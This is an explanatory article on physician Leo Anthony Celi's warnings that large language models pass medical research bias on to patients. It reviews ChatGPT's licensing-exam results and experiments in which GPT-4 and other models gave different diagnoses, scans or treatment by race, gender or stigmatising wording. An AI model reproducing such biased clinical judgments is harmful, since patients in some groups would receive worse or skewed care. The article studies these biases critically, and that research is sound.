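# Leo Anthony Celi's warnings about large language models in healthcare

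## What did Celi warn about when ChatGPT passed the medical licensing exam?

Leo Anthony Celi is an intensive-care physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, a senior research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a part-time associate professor at Harvard Medical School. Since early 2023 he has warned that AI chatbots can pass the biases of medical research on to patients. His MIT laboratory built and maintains MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a free database of de-identified patient records. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Leo Celi and the 'Holy Grail of Personalized Medicine'*, MIMIC began when his colleague Roger Mark pushed a computer on a cart through the Beth Israel Deaconess intensive-care unit and plugged it into one patient's monitor at a time. Working on such records made Celi attentive to how medical data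 are produced, including which patients never reach intensive care and so never enter the database. He told Anne Trafton in *How to help students recognize potential bias in their AI datasets* that MIMIC took a decade to get a decent structure, and got one only because users kept telling his team "how bad MIMIC was".

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text, called its training data, to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made the technology famous. Bias here means a systematic difference, without medical justification, in how well or how fairly medicine describes, diagnoses or treats different groups of patients. Health inequity is an avoidable and unfair difference in health or care between groups, and bias is one of its causes. Celi's usual example is the pulse oximeter,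 a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. He told Trafton that it overestimates oxygen in people of colour because its trials enrolled too few of them. A model trained on those readings picks up the same error.

### The exam study

In February 2023, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues reported in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* that ChatGPT had performed "at or near the passing threshold" of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the three-part test that doctors must pass to practise in the US. Step 1 covers basic science, Step 2 CK adds clinical reasoning and management, and candidates usually take Step 3 after at least six months of postgraduate training.

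Because the real exam is secret, Kung and colleagues used 376 sample questions from the exam's website. These were published in June 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended, so that the answers could not have been in that data. Removing the questions with images or graphs left about 350. They gave ChatGPT each question in three forms: open-ended, with the answer choices deleted; multiple choice as printed; and multiple choice with an instruction to justify each choice. Two physicians, working separately, marked every response as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, and a third settled the 21 items on which they disagreed.

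ChatGPT's score depends heavily on whether indeterminate responses, the ones that gave no clear answer, are counted. The table shows the percentage correct when Kung and colleagues left them out and when they counted them. The pass mark varies by year but is roughly 60%.

| Question format | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 75.0 / 45.4 | 61.5 / 54.1 | 68.8 / 61.5 |
| Multiple choice as printed | 55.8 / 36.1 | 59.1 / 56.9 | 61.3 / 55.7 |
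| Multiple choice with reasons | 64.5 / 41.2 | 52.4 / 49.5 | 65.2 / 59.8 |

Six of the nine results clear 60% if unclear answers are left out, but only one does if they are counted. Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* that human candidates get no credit for questions they leave blank. By that rule, ChatGPT failed all three steps in the only format candidates face. Yaneva and colleagues worked for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the exam, so they had a stake in the matter. But their own rerun was more favorable to ChatGPT than Kung's. They gave it all 377 sample items three times, without the images, and it scored 61–64% on Step 1, 68–72% on Step 2 CK and 58–64% on Step 3. The Step 3 samples were easier than the real test, and ChatGPT answered a fifth of all items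 correctly in one run and incorrectly in another.

So "passed" was a generous description of ChatGPT's result in February 2023, but it soon became a fair one. On practice questions in the style of Step 3, *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?* reported scores of 56.9% for the version Kung tested and 84.7% for its successor, ChatGPT 4.

### The editorial

The journal, *PLOS Digital Health*, published an editorial alongside the study. Celi, whom PLOS's *Editors-in-Chief* page lists as an editor-in-chief of the journal, was the third of five authors, with Amarachi Mbakwe, Ismini Lourentzou, Oren Mechanic and Alon Dagan. The editorial, *ChatGPT passing USMLE shines a spotlight on the flaws of medical education* (Mbakwe, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023), treated the result mainly as a judgment on the exam.

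Mbakwe and colleagues argue that powerful academic institutions in high-income countries dominate medical research. The patients these institutions study may not represent the world's patients, yet textbooks present the findings as general knowledge. Whoever has "the loudest voice" produces the content that fills the internet, and ChatGPT was trained on that content. The group found it frightening that this potentially biased material was enough to pass a medical exam. They reasoned that an exam a program can pass this way does not check whether candidates can spot the bias in what they know. In their view, medical courses mostly fail even to tell students that the problem exists.

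Celi therefore criticizes medical education, arguing that multiple-choice questions create "false certainty" because they imply one right answer when practice often has several defensible ones. Teachers present models of disease but say little about how they were derived or how uncertain they remain. The exam then rewards students for memorizing those models more than for seeing where they fail.

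Celi had seen in his own practice that textbook knowledge can fall short for a particular patient. His MIT IMES profile, *Leo Anthony Celi*, describes a patient who needed blood thinners because of two mechanical heart valves but was recovering from an infection that had left brain abscesses, which made blood thinners dangerous. Local experts and the literature offered only general recommendations, mostly based on opinion or small trials, so it is hard to see what the correct exam answer would have been. The team cautiously restarted the drug. Four days later, one of the abscesses bled massively and the patient needed emergency surgery.

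MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Celi alone from the same week, repeats much of the editorial word for word, but his answer about the benefits of AI goes further. He said that models "do not evaluate the quality and the bias" of their training content and that their output comes with no level of uncertainty. He added that medicine's "ground truths", the facts used to check a model, shift continuously, and there is currently no way to tell when they have drifted. Still, he said that doctors' own decisions carry unconscious bias and that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good, and he had "no doubt AI will deliver its promise once we have optimized the data input".

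Celi's optimism is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he said. If medical truths keep changing and nobody can tell when, optimising the data once is not enough. Somebody has to keep doing it, and has to know when it needs doing. Still, Celi plainly did not oppose medical AI, and people who quote him as an opponent leave out half the interview.

### Does a pass count against the exam?

ChatGPT's pass is weaker evidence against the exam than the editorial supposed. It shows that the exam rewards memorising only if ChatGPT passed by memorising, and the sample questions were new to it. It may have combined remembered facts, but so do students. Yaneva and colleagues also compared the items that ChatGPT answered correctly with those that real candidates had found easy. The correlation was weak on the first two steps (0.22 and 0.23) and almost absent on Step 3 (0.03). ChatGPT and human candidates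 seem to reach their answers differently, and an exam can distinguish competent from incompetent doctors even if software passes it by a different method.

One of their findings cuts in both directions. ChatGPT did far worse on questions about biostatistics, epidemiology, research ethics and regulation, with 32% correct against 67% on everything else. Part of that material concerns how medical knowledge comes about, the very thing that the editorial accused the exam of neglecting. So the exam does test it, if only in 25 of the 377 items, and the program of early 2023 was bad at it. (Those items may simply have been harder; Yaneva and colleagues did not adjust for difficulty.)

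The exam's administrators replied within a day of the editorial. USMLE (2023) called the success unsurprising, since the practice questions largely reflect medical knowledge available online, and said there was "insufficient evidence" that AI could pass the actual exam, which includes pictures, heart sounds and simulated patients. The first point supports the editorial's strongest argument. If the exam and the internet contain the same medical knowledge, they also share its gaps. A model that has learned a skewed account of a disease will give the skewed answer, and that answer will match a key drawn from the same literature. A pass is therefore not evidence for or against bias, whether ChatGPT scored 56% or 96%.

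Mbakwe and colleagues also had no evidence that language models were passing bias on to patients. The "horror stories" in their references concern a Chicago police list of likely offenders, a father whom Google flagged as a criminal over photographs taken for a doctor, and failed predictions of school grades and evictions. None involves a language model. The inference that language models would pass bias on to patients was reasonable in February 2023, but nobody had yet tested it on GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following month.

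### Reasoning, three years on

The editorial also said that ChatGPT "lacks thoughtful reasoning like humans". That was a fair enough description of the program that winter, but it is now a poor reason to think that language models cannot do diagnostic work.

The best evidence comes partly from Celi's own hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models against doctors. For 76 real cases from the hospital's emergency department, they asked o1, an older model and two senior physicians for a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Two other physicians graded the lists and could hardly ever tell whether a person or a machine had written them. At triage, when the least is known about a patient, o1 named the exact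 or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two doctors. By admission, the figures were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the doctors.

Memorised cases do not explain this. In another test, Brodeur and colleagues used six cases that had never been released, to prevent memorisation, and o1-preview, an early version, scored a median of 97%. Physicians using conventional resources in an earlier study had scored 74%, though with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The gap was much wider on five cases about what to do next for a patient, where the model scored 89% and physicians 34%. The model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that must not be missed, which may be the list that matters most for safety. All the cases were presented as text, so no one had to look at a patient or hear how distressed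 they sounded.

A fair objection is that these cases come with the facts already gathered. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into encounters that begin with two or three sentences, after which the model must request each finding or test. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, and up to 85.5% when Microsoft's software had it play a panel of five doctors who challenge one another. Twenty-one American and British generalists averaged 20% on the 56 newest cases, but they had no search engine, textbook or colleague to consult. The cases included no healthy people, so nobody knows how often the system would diagnose disease in someone who has none.

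In one of them, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixated on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. When the same model was arranged as a panel, it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right, at a cost of $795. Premature fixation is therefore a real weakness of these models, but it depends on how people set them up.

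Other studies reported worse results. In 2025, Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham gave 21 models 29 standard cases in stages, and medical students marked the answers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reported that the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when given full information, but failed to give an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found a similar split in 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases, with scores of 67% for diagnosis and 44% for reasoning about the alternatives. Differences in marking probably explain part of the conflict with Brodeur's results, because a list can contain the right disease and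 still omit alternatives that a textbook would include. Newer models did better in both studies.

The most recent result is also the closest to the editorial's complaint. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 319 questions about what clinical guidelines recommend, and every model got at least 311 right. They then gave the models 365 real laboratory reports without saying what the problem was, and scores fell to between 18% and 45% of the available points. The models mostly picked out the relevant findings (77%) but rarely matched them to the right evidence (17%) or made the recommendation that the physicians wanted (16%). The marking was strict, since a response had to name a supporting source to earn the evidence points, and low scores on this scale don't show how a busy doctor would have done.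 Still, the models recalled the guidelines almost perfectly but applied them unevenly, a gap that Mbakwe and colleagues said an exam would fail to reveal and that has persisted through several generations of models.

Whether any of this is reasoning "like humans" is a separate question. Physicians in *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) perceived models as relying on association and intuition, where doctors use logical inference. Patients have more reason to care about how often the models are wrong than about how they work.

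The editorial also predicted that AI "will never replace" nurses, doctors and others at the front line, because practice rests on human interaction. Diagnostic scores cannot settle this, since diagnosis is only part of the job. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions often concern where a patient should go and what to do immediately, and Brodeur told DHInsights (2026) that "in no way are we advocating that AI is ready to replace physicians". But AI could be unready now and still replace physicians later, and the editorial offers no argument that rules this out.

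### Rich-country data, patients elsewhere

Models have improved, but the imbalance that worried Celi remains. A 2025 audit cited in *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* found that the Global South accounts for less than 0.7% of the major medical datasets. The same review lists MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray collection from the MIMIC family, among the datasets that draw on a handful of American academic centres. These datasets are for models that process images as well as text, but there is little reason to expect medical text to be much more balanced. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) reports that accuracy also depends on the language of the question.

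In the one large test among recent studies, models did well on patients in a poorer country, although Celi's argument seems to predict that they would do badly. For *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) collected 539 inpatient records from Chris Hani Baragwanath, a large public hospital in Johannesburg, and had pairs of senior specialists settle the diagnosis in 300 of them. All ten commercial models scored higher than the wards' recorded diagnoses on accuracy and treatment safety, and one of the cheaper models came within 5% of the best for two cents a case. To check whether the models shared a blind spot about poorer countries, Bassett and colleagues picked 20 cases where the models' diagnoses differed most from the specialists' and sent them to their most senior panels. Those panels tended to favor the models' diagnoses, though they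 could read both answers before deciding.

The result calls for caution because the three language models that did the scoring, though calibrated against human panels, came from companies whose products were also being tested. The sample also left out patients who had missed an essential scan or test, a common problem in poor hospitals. Even so, the result weakens the argument that unrepresentative data leads to worse care, because patients in Johannesburg would otherwise be treated on an overstretched ward, not by an ideal physician. Celi acknowledged this in his interview when he said that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good.

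The comparison does not resolve Celi's central worry. Bassett and colleagues compared models with local doctors but did not test whether the same models do even better for patients in Boston. If they do, a hospital in Johannesburg could benefit from them while the gap between the two cities grew. An average across a few hundred patients can also hide errors that mostly affect one group.

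## Do experiments show that language models reproduce medical bias?

Experiments show that language models do reproduce medical bias, although the bias is less consistent than Celi's early warnings suggested and seems to be changing form as models improve. The 2023 editorial relied on examples from police software and school grades. Within a year, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) provided direct evidence about GPT-4. Celi was one of its twelve authors and contributed to the methodology and editing, but four others designed the experiments and drafted the paper. *The Lancet Digital Health* published it in January 2024 and posted a corrected version that June.

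### A thousand invented patients

Zack and colleagues began by asking GPT-4 to write clinical vignettes, which are short patient cases used for teaching or testing. They chose 18 diagnoses, including some that are about equally common in every demographic group, such as COVID-19, and others that are not, such as multiple sclerosis. For each diagnosis, they worded the request in ten ways, always asking for the patient's demographic details, and ran each version 100 times. This gave them 1,000 invented patients per diagnosis to compare with American prevalence figures.

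Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in women and people of African ancestry. GPT-4 greatly exaggerated these differences. It made the patient Black in 966 of 1,000 vignettes, female in 835, and both in 810. The real share of women is about 64%, according to figures cited by Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. GPT-4 also made 97% of its rheumatoid arthritis patients women, compared with about 66% in reality. A student who learned from these cases would hardly ever see a white man with sarcoidosis, and might not consider the diagnosis when treating one.

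For diseases that affect the sexes about equally, GPT-4 mostly wrote about men. It generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, except in cases of tuberculosis and hepatitis B, where it overrepresented them.

Simple instructions did not fix this. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group, little changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it overcorrected and produced too many women and too many Black patients for every disease. Mentioning that the user taught medicine in Canada generally led it to produce more white patients, although Canada is more racially diverse than the United States.

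### Same symptoms, different patient

Skewed teaching cases don't show that GPT-4 would treat real patients differently by race or gender, though they are a problem for teachers. To test for different treatment, Zack and colleagues chose 19 cases where race and gender should not affect the differential diagnosis, all from NEJM Healer, a training tool for medical students. They gave GPT-4 a summary of one or two sentences, changed only the patient's race or gender, and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, the dangerous diagnoses to rule out, the next tests and the treatment. They repeated each prompt 25 times.

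In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever). GPT-4 ranked that diagnosis first for every White patient, male or female, but for only 42 of 50 Black men, 32 of 50 Hispanic men and 32 of 50 Asian men. For the rest of these men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

In another case, the patient was short of breath because of a blood clot in the lungs. GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety disorder higher for women than for men, which Zack and colleagues call troubling. But this result is much less worrying than the sore-throat one, because GPT-4 ranked the clot first for everyone and panic around eighth, so a doctor who read the list from the top would have looked for the clot in any patient.

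The patient's race or gender significantly changed where GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in seven of the 19 cases. But no group fared consistently worse, so these results do not show that GPT-4 gives minority patients worse diagnoses overall. Zack and colleagues conclude that average scores can hide the bias, because a group that fares worse in one case fares better in another.

GPT-4 suggested advanced imaging, such as a CT or MRI scan, for Black patients 9 percentage points less often than for White patients (34% against 43%). Differences in referrals to specialists were not significant. Nobody established which imaging rate was correct, and some scans are unnecessary, but the rates should have been the same because the symptoms were identical.

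The group also gave GPT-4 a cardiology vignette that earlier researchers had used to test heart specialists for gender bias. The model rated a stress test, which monitors the heart during exertion, as highly important for 58% of women and 71% of men, over 200 runs for each.

The last test used eight cases, adapted from a study of unconscious bias in nurses, to examine how GPT-4 rates patients. GPT-4 rated its agreement with 22 statements about the patients on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings differed significantly by race or gender for five of the statements, and not all of these differences followed the expected stereotype. White men got the highest average rating for exaggerating their pain (3.84, compared with 2.24 for Black women). But Black men got a higher average rating than any group of women for abusing the opioid Percocet, although that average, 2.80, was still on the "disagree"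 side of neutral.

### What a vignette can prove

In a vignette, researchers can change only the patient's race. If the model's answer changes too, and they have repeated the test enough times to rule out chance, race is the reason. Real records don't allow this comparison because patients of different races also differ in income, insurance and much else.

This design makes the experiment less realistic. GPT-4 saw only a sentence or two about each patient, so the words "Hispanic man" probably affected its answers more than they would in a 20-page chart. The study used only 19 diagnostic cases, and it tested GPT-4 on generating advice, whereas many hospitals want a model to summarise notes, a task that Zack and colleagues expect to be less prone to bias. Removing race from the record doesn't hide it from a model either, because, as Ahsan and colleagues note, language models can often infer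 race from clinical notes that never mention it.

Human clinicians are biased too, so a hospital choosing whether to use a model needs to know which is worse. The study offers little evidence on this. No doctors worked through the NEJM Healer cases with the races swapped, and the nurses' vignettes originally varied the patient's job, not race or gender. Only the cardiology case has human results for comparison, and they differ from GPT-4's. The cardiologists showed no significant gender difference in their ratings of stress tests, but they were more likely to rate angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, as highly useful for men. GPT-4 also rated angiography higher for men, though only slightly (5.29 against 5.02 out of 10), but unlike the cardiologists it showed a gender gap for stress tests as well. It also rated both tests lower than the cardiologists did, for men and women alike.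 These differences are some evidence against the idea that a model simply copies the profession's prejudices.

### Who decides what counts as bias?

Ranked lists are easy to score, but chatbots mostly give patients paragraphs, which someone has to judge. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for judging them and tests it on Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model. Celi was one of the paper's 30 authors, most of whom were at Google.

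The toolbox has seven sets of adversarial questions, written to provoke bad answers, with 4,619 examples in all. Some questions contain a prejudiced premise to test whether the model corrects it. One set covers health disparities in the United States, and another covers tropical diseases. Two draw on Med-PaLM 2's past failures, one written by hand and the other by a language model. The last two contain pairs of questions that differ only in a detail such as the patient's race or country.

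Raters then used one of three rubrics to judge a single answer, compare two answers to the same question, or compare the answers to a pair of questions. The rubrics cover six kinds of bias: inaccuracy for some groups, leaving groups out, stereotyping, ignoring social causes of poor health, failing to challenge a prejudiced premise, and withholding help or information.

Health equity experts saw bias in 12.6% of answers to the adversarial questions but in only 3.0% of answers to ordinary health queries. The adversarial questions drew out more bias, as intended, so the lower figure is the better guide to everyday use. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) similarly tested GPT-4o with adversarial questions about end-of-life care, and its three expert raters also saw bias in a substantial share of answers.

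The raters disagreed a good deal. On one mixed set of questions, doctors saw bias in 7.8% of answers and equity experts in 22.0%, but across the adversarial sets the two groups were close (14.1% and 12.6%). Members of the public, especially younger people, reported more bias than either group, and Black participants reported more than white ones. Agreement within each group was mostly modest or poor. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that doctors may look for biological explanations and equity experts for social ones, while the public draws on experience. They don't claim to know who is right, since there are no established correct ratings to compare against.

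In one answer, Med-PaLM 2 repeated the misconception that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five doctors and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters also passed answers that recommended outdated kidney-function formulas with an adjustment for race. Tiredness may explain some of these misses, and Pfohl and colleagues concede that their method may undercount bias. But we would also expect these misses from Celi's argument about exams, because graders who learned from the same literature as the model may share its mistakes.

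### Does the bias come from the training data?

Celi has always attributed bias in models to the text they learn from. Two studies he co-authored in 2024 tested this explanation, and neither clearly supports it.

In *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024), Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, with Celi as last author, searched a huge public collection of web text for the 18 diseases Zack had used. They counted how often a word for a race or gender appeared within the same 100 words as a disease. Of the racial terms near diseases, 46% referred to Black people, who make up 12% of the US population. This fits GPT-4's tendency to make patients Black, although some of the count is noise because "black" is also a colour. But GPT-4 exaggerated far more than the text did. It also overstated tuberculosis among Hispanic people, whom the text mentioned too rarely alongside the disease. Hansen and colleagues call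 their results "mixed". They suggest that a model may pick up strong associations from a small part of the text, or indirectly, by linking race to poverty and poverty to illness.

GPT-4 is an awkward subject for such a test because OpenAI has not published its training data. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, got round this with two families of open models, Pythia and Mamba, whose developers trained them only on The Pile, a public text collection. Celi is a co-author here too. The method has three steps:

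1. For 89 diseases, count how often The Pile mentions each demographic group near the disease, and rank the groups.
2. Give the model sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", measure how probable it finds each one, and rank the groups again.
3. For the 15 diseases with good official statistics, rank the groups by real prevalence.

Chen and colleagues then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. For any two rankings, this is the number of pairs of groups that appear in the same order in both, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

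The models scored close to zero at identifying which groups actually suffer most from each disease. Other open models did no better, and none of those tested, including versions of Llama and Mistral, scored above 0.35. Neither extra training on medical text nor training on human feedback helped. The answers also varied by language, with the Llama 2 models favouring Black patients in English and Spanish but white patients in Chinese and French.

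The scores were usually higher against The Pile, particularly for gender, as Celi would expect. But the race mentioned most often in the text was frequently not the one the model ranked first, and the larger models followed the text less closely on gender than the small ones did. So Chen and colleagues' results are better evidence that models are poorly grounded in medical reality than that the training text explains why. In fairness to Celi, word counts are a crude measure of what a model learns from a text, because they don't distinguish white patients from white blood cells, or a stereotype from a sentence debunking it.

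A better test is to change the training text. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compares models trained on a new 89-billion-token collection of healthcare text with models trained on general web text. Both sets of models prescribed opioids differently by patient group, but the patterns were not the same. The healthcare-trained models overprescribed for Native American and Middle Eastern patients and underprescribed for the elderly. This is good evidence that training data affect bias. It is less encouraging for Celi's hope that optimising the data will let AI fulfil its promise, because the specialised medical text produced a different set of biases, and changing the model design altered them again.

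The link between training data and model output is more direct for plain falsehoods. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found in *How does my language model understand clinical text?* that a non-negligible share of documents in the large training collections support disputed medical claims, which models can repeat.

Researchers can now locate some of these associations inside a model. Ahsan and colleagues got an open model, OLMo, to generate sarcoidosis patients with the same skewed demographics as GPT-4's, then found that the activity of one middle layer encoded the patient's gender. When they overwrote that activity with a strong enough "male" signal, the model made every patient with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis a man. In the example they excerpt, little else of substance changed. The model's representation of race was more spread out and harder to change.

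### Newer models

In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies and counted 22 that had found bias. That count is open to some doubt because their own table lists four studies with little or no bias, including one by Ito and colleagues in which GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by race. Several of the other studies concern legal language, student advice or Spanish adjectives. Omar and colleagues also warn that studies that find no bias are less likely to be published. Their search ended in July 2024, so the review covers models that are now several generations old.

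The strongest evidence that this bias has decreased comes from *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The researchers wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, and made 128 versions of each by varying details such as name, age, gender and race, though the sickle cell patients were all Black. These details had little effect on the treatment the models chose.

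The wording of the note had a large effect. Huang and colleagues kept every medical fact but replaced neutral phrases with language that doctors sometimes use. A patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who was "insisting" on it, and a patient who struggled to get to the pharmacy became "noncompliant". All nine models then leaned towards less intensive care. One such sentence shifted decisions, and more sentences shifted them further. Earlier experiments had found the same weakness in human doctors.

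The models in the main test answered with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. When Huang and colleagues increased the reasoning on the worst-affected models, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Asking a model to rewrite the note neutrally before deciding worked less well.

This changes Celi's warning more than it refutes it. If a doctor writes that a patient "claims" to be in pain, a model can pass that doubt on to everyone who relies on its advice, even if its training text was free of bias. Doctors use such phrases more often about some patients than others, so a model that ignores the race stated in a note could still treat racial groups differently. Huang and colleagues did not measure this effect on racial groups, and they used invented notes.

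Two other recent studies report more old-fashioned bias, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not matter. The top five diagnoses for the male and female versions differed in content in 58% to 78% of cases. But models' answers vary from run to run, and the gap widened as the researchers increased the randomness. It is hard to say how much of the gap is sex bias without knowing how much two sets of answers about the same man would differ. The models were also from 2024 and early 2025, and one was a budget version. There is stronger evidence of bias in how the models guessed a patient's sex. All four labelled every cardiology patient male and every psychiatry patient female, though they mostly abstained when given the option.

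In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven current chatbots which of two ten-year-olds was at higher risk of obesity, all else being equal. The chatbots picked the poorer child in 40 of 42 comparisons, and most of them usually picked a Black or Hispanic child over a white one. Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the US, and asking a model to choose between two children encourages it to use that fact, but doing so is a mistake when all else is equal. Wang and colleagues also found that Western models tended to rate rural children as higher risk and Chinese models urban ones, although all the questions were in English. This is at least consistent with Celi's view that models reflect where their text comes from.

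The direction of racial bias varies between studies. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Omar's group with 1.7 million outputs from nine models, which recommended urgent care or invasive procedures more often than was justified for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. In Zack's study, the model recommended fewer scans for Black patients. A hospital that corrected for one of these biases could make the other worse.

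### Could models make care fairer?

Emma Pierson and her co-authors argue that researchers have focused too much on guarding against biased models and should also look for uses that reduce inequity. This is sensible, because a biased model can still help the people who get the worst medical care, as the Johannesburg results suggested.

Language models have compared well with people in some experiments. Omar and colleagues review a study in which Valencia and colleagues had GPT models translate common questions about kidney transplants into Spanish, with prompts tailored to Hispanic patients. The results were more accurate and more culturally sensitive than human translations. Pfohl and colleagues set out to find harm, but when their raters compared Med-PaLM 2's answers to ordinary health questions with physicians' answers, they usually saw no difference in bias. When they did see one, they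 more often judged the model's answer less biased.

Neither result shows that anyone's health improved. Using models to remove prejudice from medical records is an attractive idea but looks premature, because the models Huang tested were poor at removing the language that influenced them.

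## What does Celi want done before these models are used on patients?

In February 2023 Celi said that medicine must "address the problem of data bias before we can leverage LLMs", according to MIT News' *Leo Anthony Celi on ChatGPT and medicine*. Taken literally, that condition is very demanding, because there is no agreed way to tell when medicine has met it. His later proposals are more practical. He wants outsiders to scrutinise the models, a wider range of people to produce medical data and research, and regulators to ask more of developers. The case for wider participation is largely his own, while the detailed proposals on scrutiny and regulation come from papers he co-authored.

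### Peer review for GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report in the style of an academic paper. It also published a system card, which is a developer's account of a model's risks and the steps taken against them. OpenAI did not write either document for formal peer review, but Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues reviewed both in *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card* (2024). Celi was twelfth of the 13 authors.

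The twelve reviewers came from six countries, and their backgrounds included AI, law, public health, social science and bioethics. Each read the documents alone and commented using criteria drawn partly from guidelines for medical prediction models, but could also raise other points. The group then sorted all the comments under headings, and every reviewer checked the result.

The reviewers praised OpenAI for testing the model on many exams and in many languages, and for publishing a system card longer than the report itself. The card covers risks such as invented facts, harmful advice and stereotyping, and they worked out what some of these would mean in medicine. For example, a model built to tell patients about clinical trials might become so persuasive that it undermines their informed consent.

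They complained mainly about the training data. OpenAI said it had used public data, such as internet text, and data licensed from other companies, but gave few other details, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could only guess which biases GPT-4 had learned. The reviewers also wanted to know who had rated the model's answers during training and what instructions they had been given, because the model learns to give the answers those people prefer.

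GPT-4 also gave no estimate of how likely each answer was to be right and no source that a doctor could check, so a guess would look the same as an established fact. Gallifant and colleagues thought this should limit where people use the model. They also thought multiple-choice exams were a poor test of a program that people mostly ask for short written answers.

The reviewers worried that doctors would type patients' details into prompts that OpenAI might later use for training. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds only organisations involved in providing care. Removing names from records also protects people less when someone can combine the remaining details with other sources. The reviewers were also concerned about intellectual property, since a model can reproduce documents or code that belong to someone else.

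The last gap concerned values. OpenAI acknowledged that the experts who had tested GPT-4 for dangers came mainly from Western countries and universities. It had also adjusted the model to allow some harmful but legal information, such as where to find cheap tobacco. It did not explain how it decided what to permit, and a public health doctor might well have decided differently.

The group acknowledged that they had to judge GPT-4 mainly from OpenAI's own documents, and their review appeared ten months after the model's release. Unlike a journal's reviewers, who can hold up a paper until its authors answer them, they could not hold up GPT-4 until OpenAI answered. They concluded that the industry's self-audit "is not sufficient" and asked for a regular process for reviewing industry research, standards of confidence that a model must meet before high-risk use, and monitoring afterwards.

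Disclosing the training data would probably do less about bias than the review implies. Chen and colleagues found only a loose link between a model's training data and which patients it associates with a disease, and Zack and colleagues showed that GPT-4 produced stereotyped patients without having access to its training data. Disclosure would help more with privacy and with checking whether the training data included the questions used to test a model.

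### A checklist for researchers

Celi had a clearer role in TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist of what researchers should report in studies of language models in medicine. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists him as one of five members of the project's steering group. The checklist extends TRIPOD, a 2015 standard for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. The group started with 64 candidate items and surveyed invited experts. The published checklist has 19 items divided into 50 subitems. Of the subitems, 32 apply to every study and the rest apply only to particular study designs or tasks.

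Researchers must give the model's name, version and last training date, and the prompts they used. They must also give the dates of the oldest and newest text in the training and test data, so readers can judge whether the answers could have been in the training data. For this reason, Kung and colleagues chose exam questions published after ChatGPT's training data ended. If people graded the answers, the paper should describe the graders' qualifications and how closely they agreed. Researchers testing a model for clinical use must also state who will use it and how much it may do without human oversight.

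TRIPOD-LLM sets no standard for how well a model must perform, so a study could satisfy every item even if the model it describes is dangerous. It also cannot make the developer of a closed model disclose its training data. Researchers may list the source of the data as "unknown" or state that the developer has not released it.

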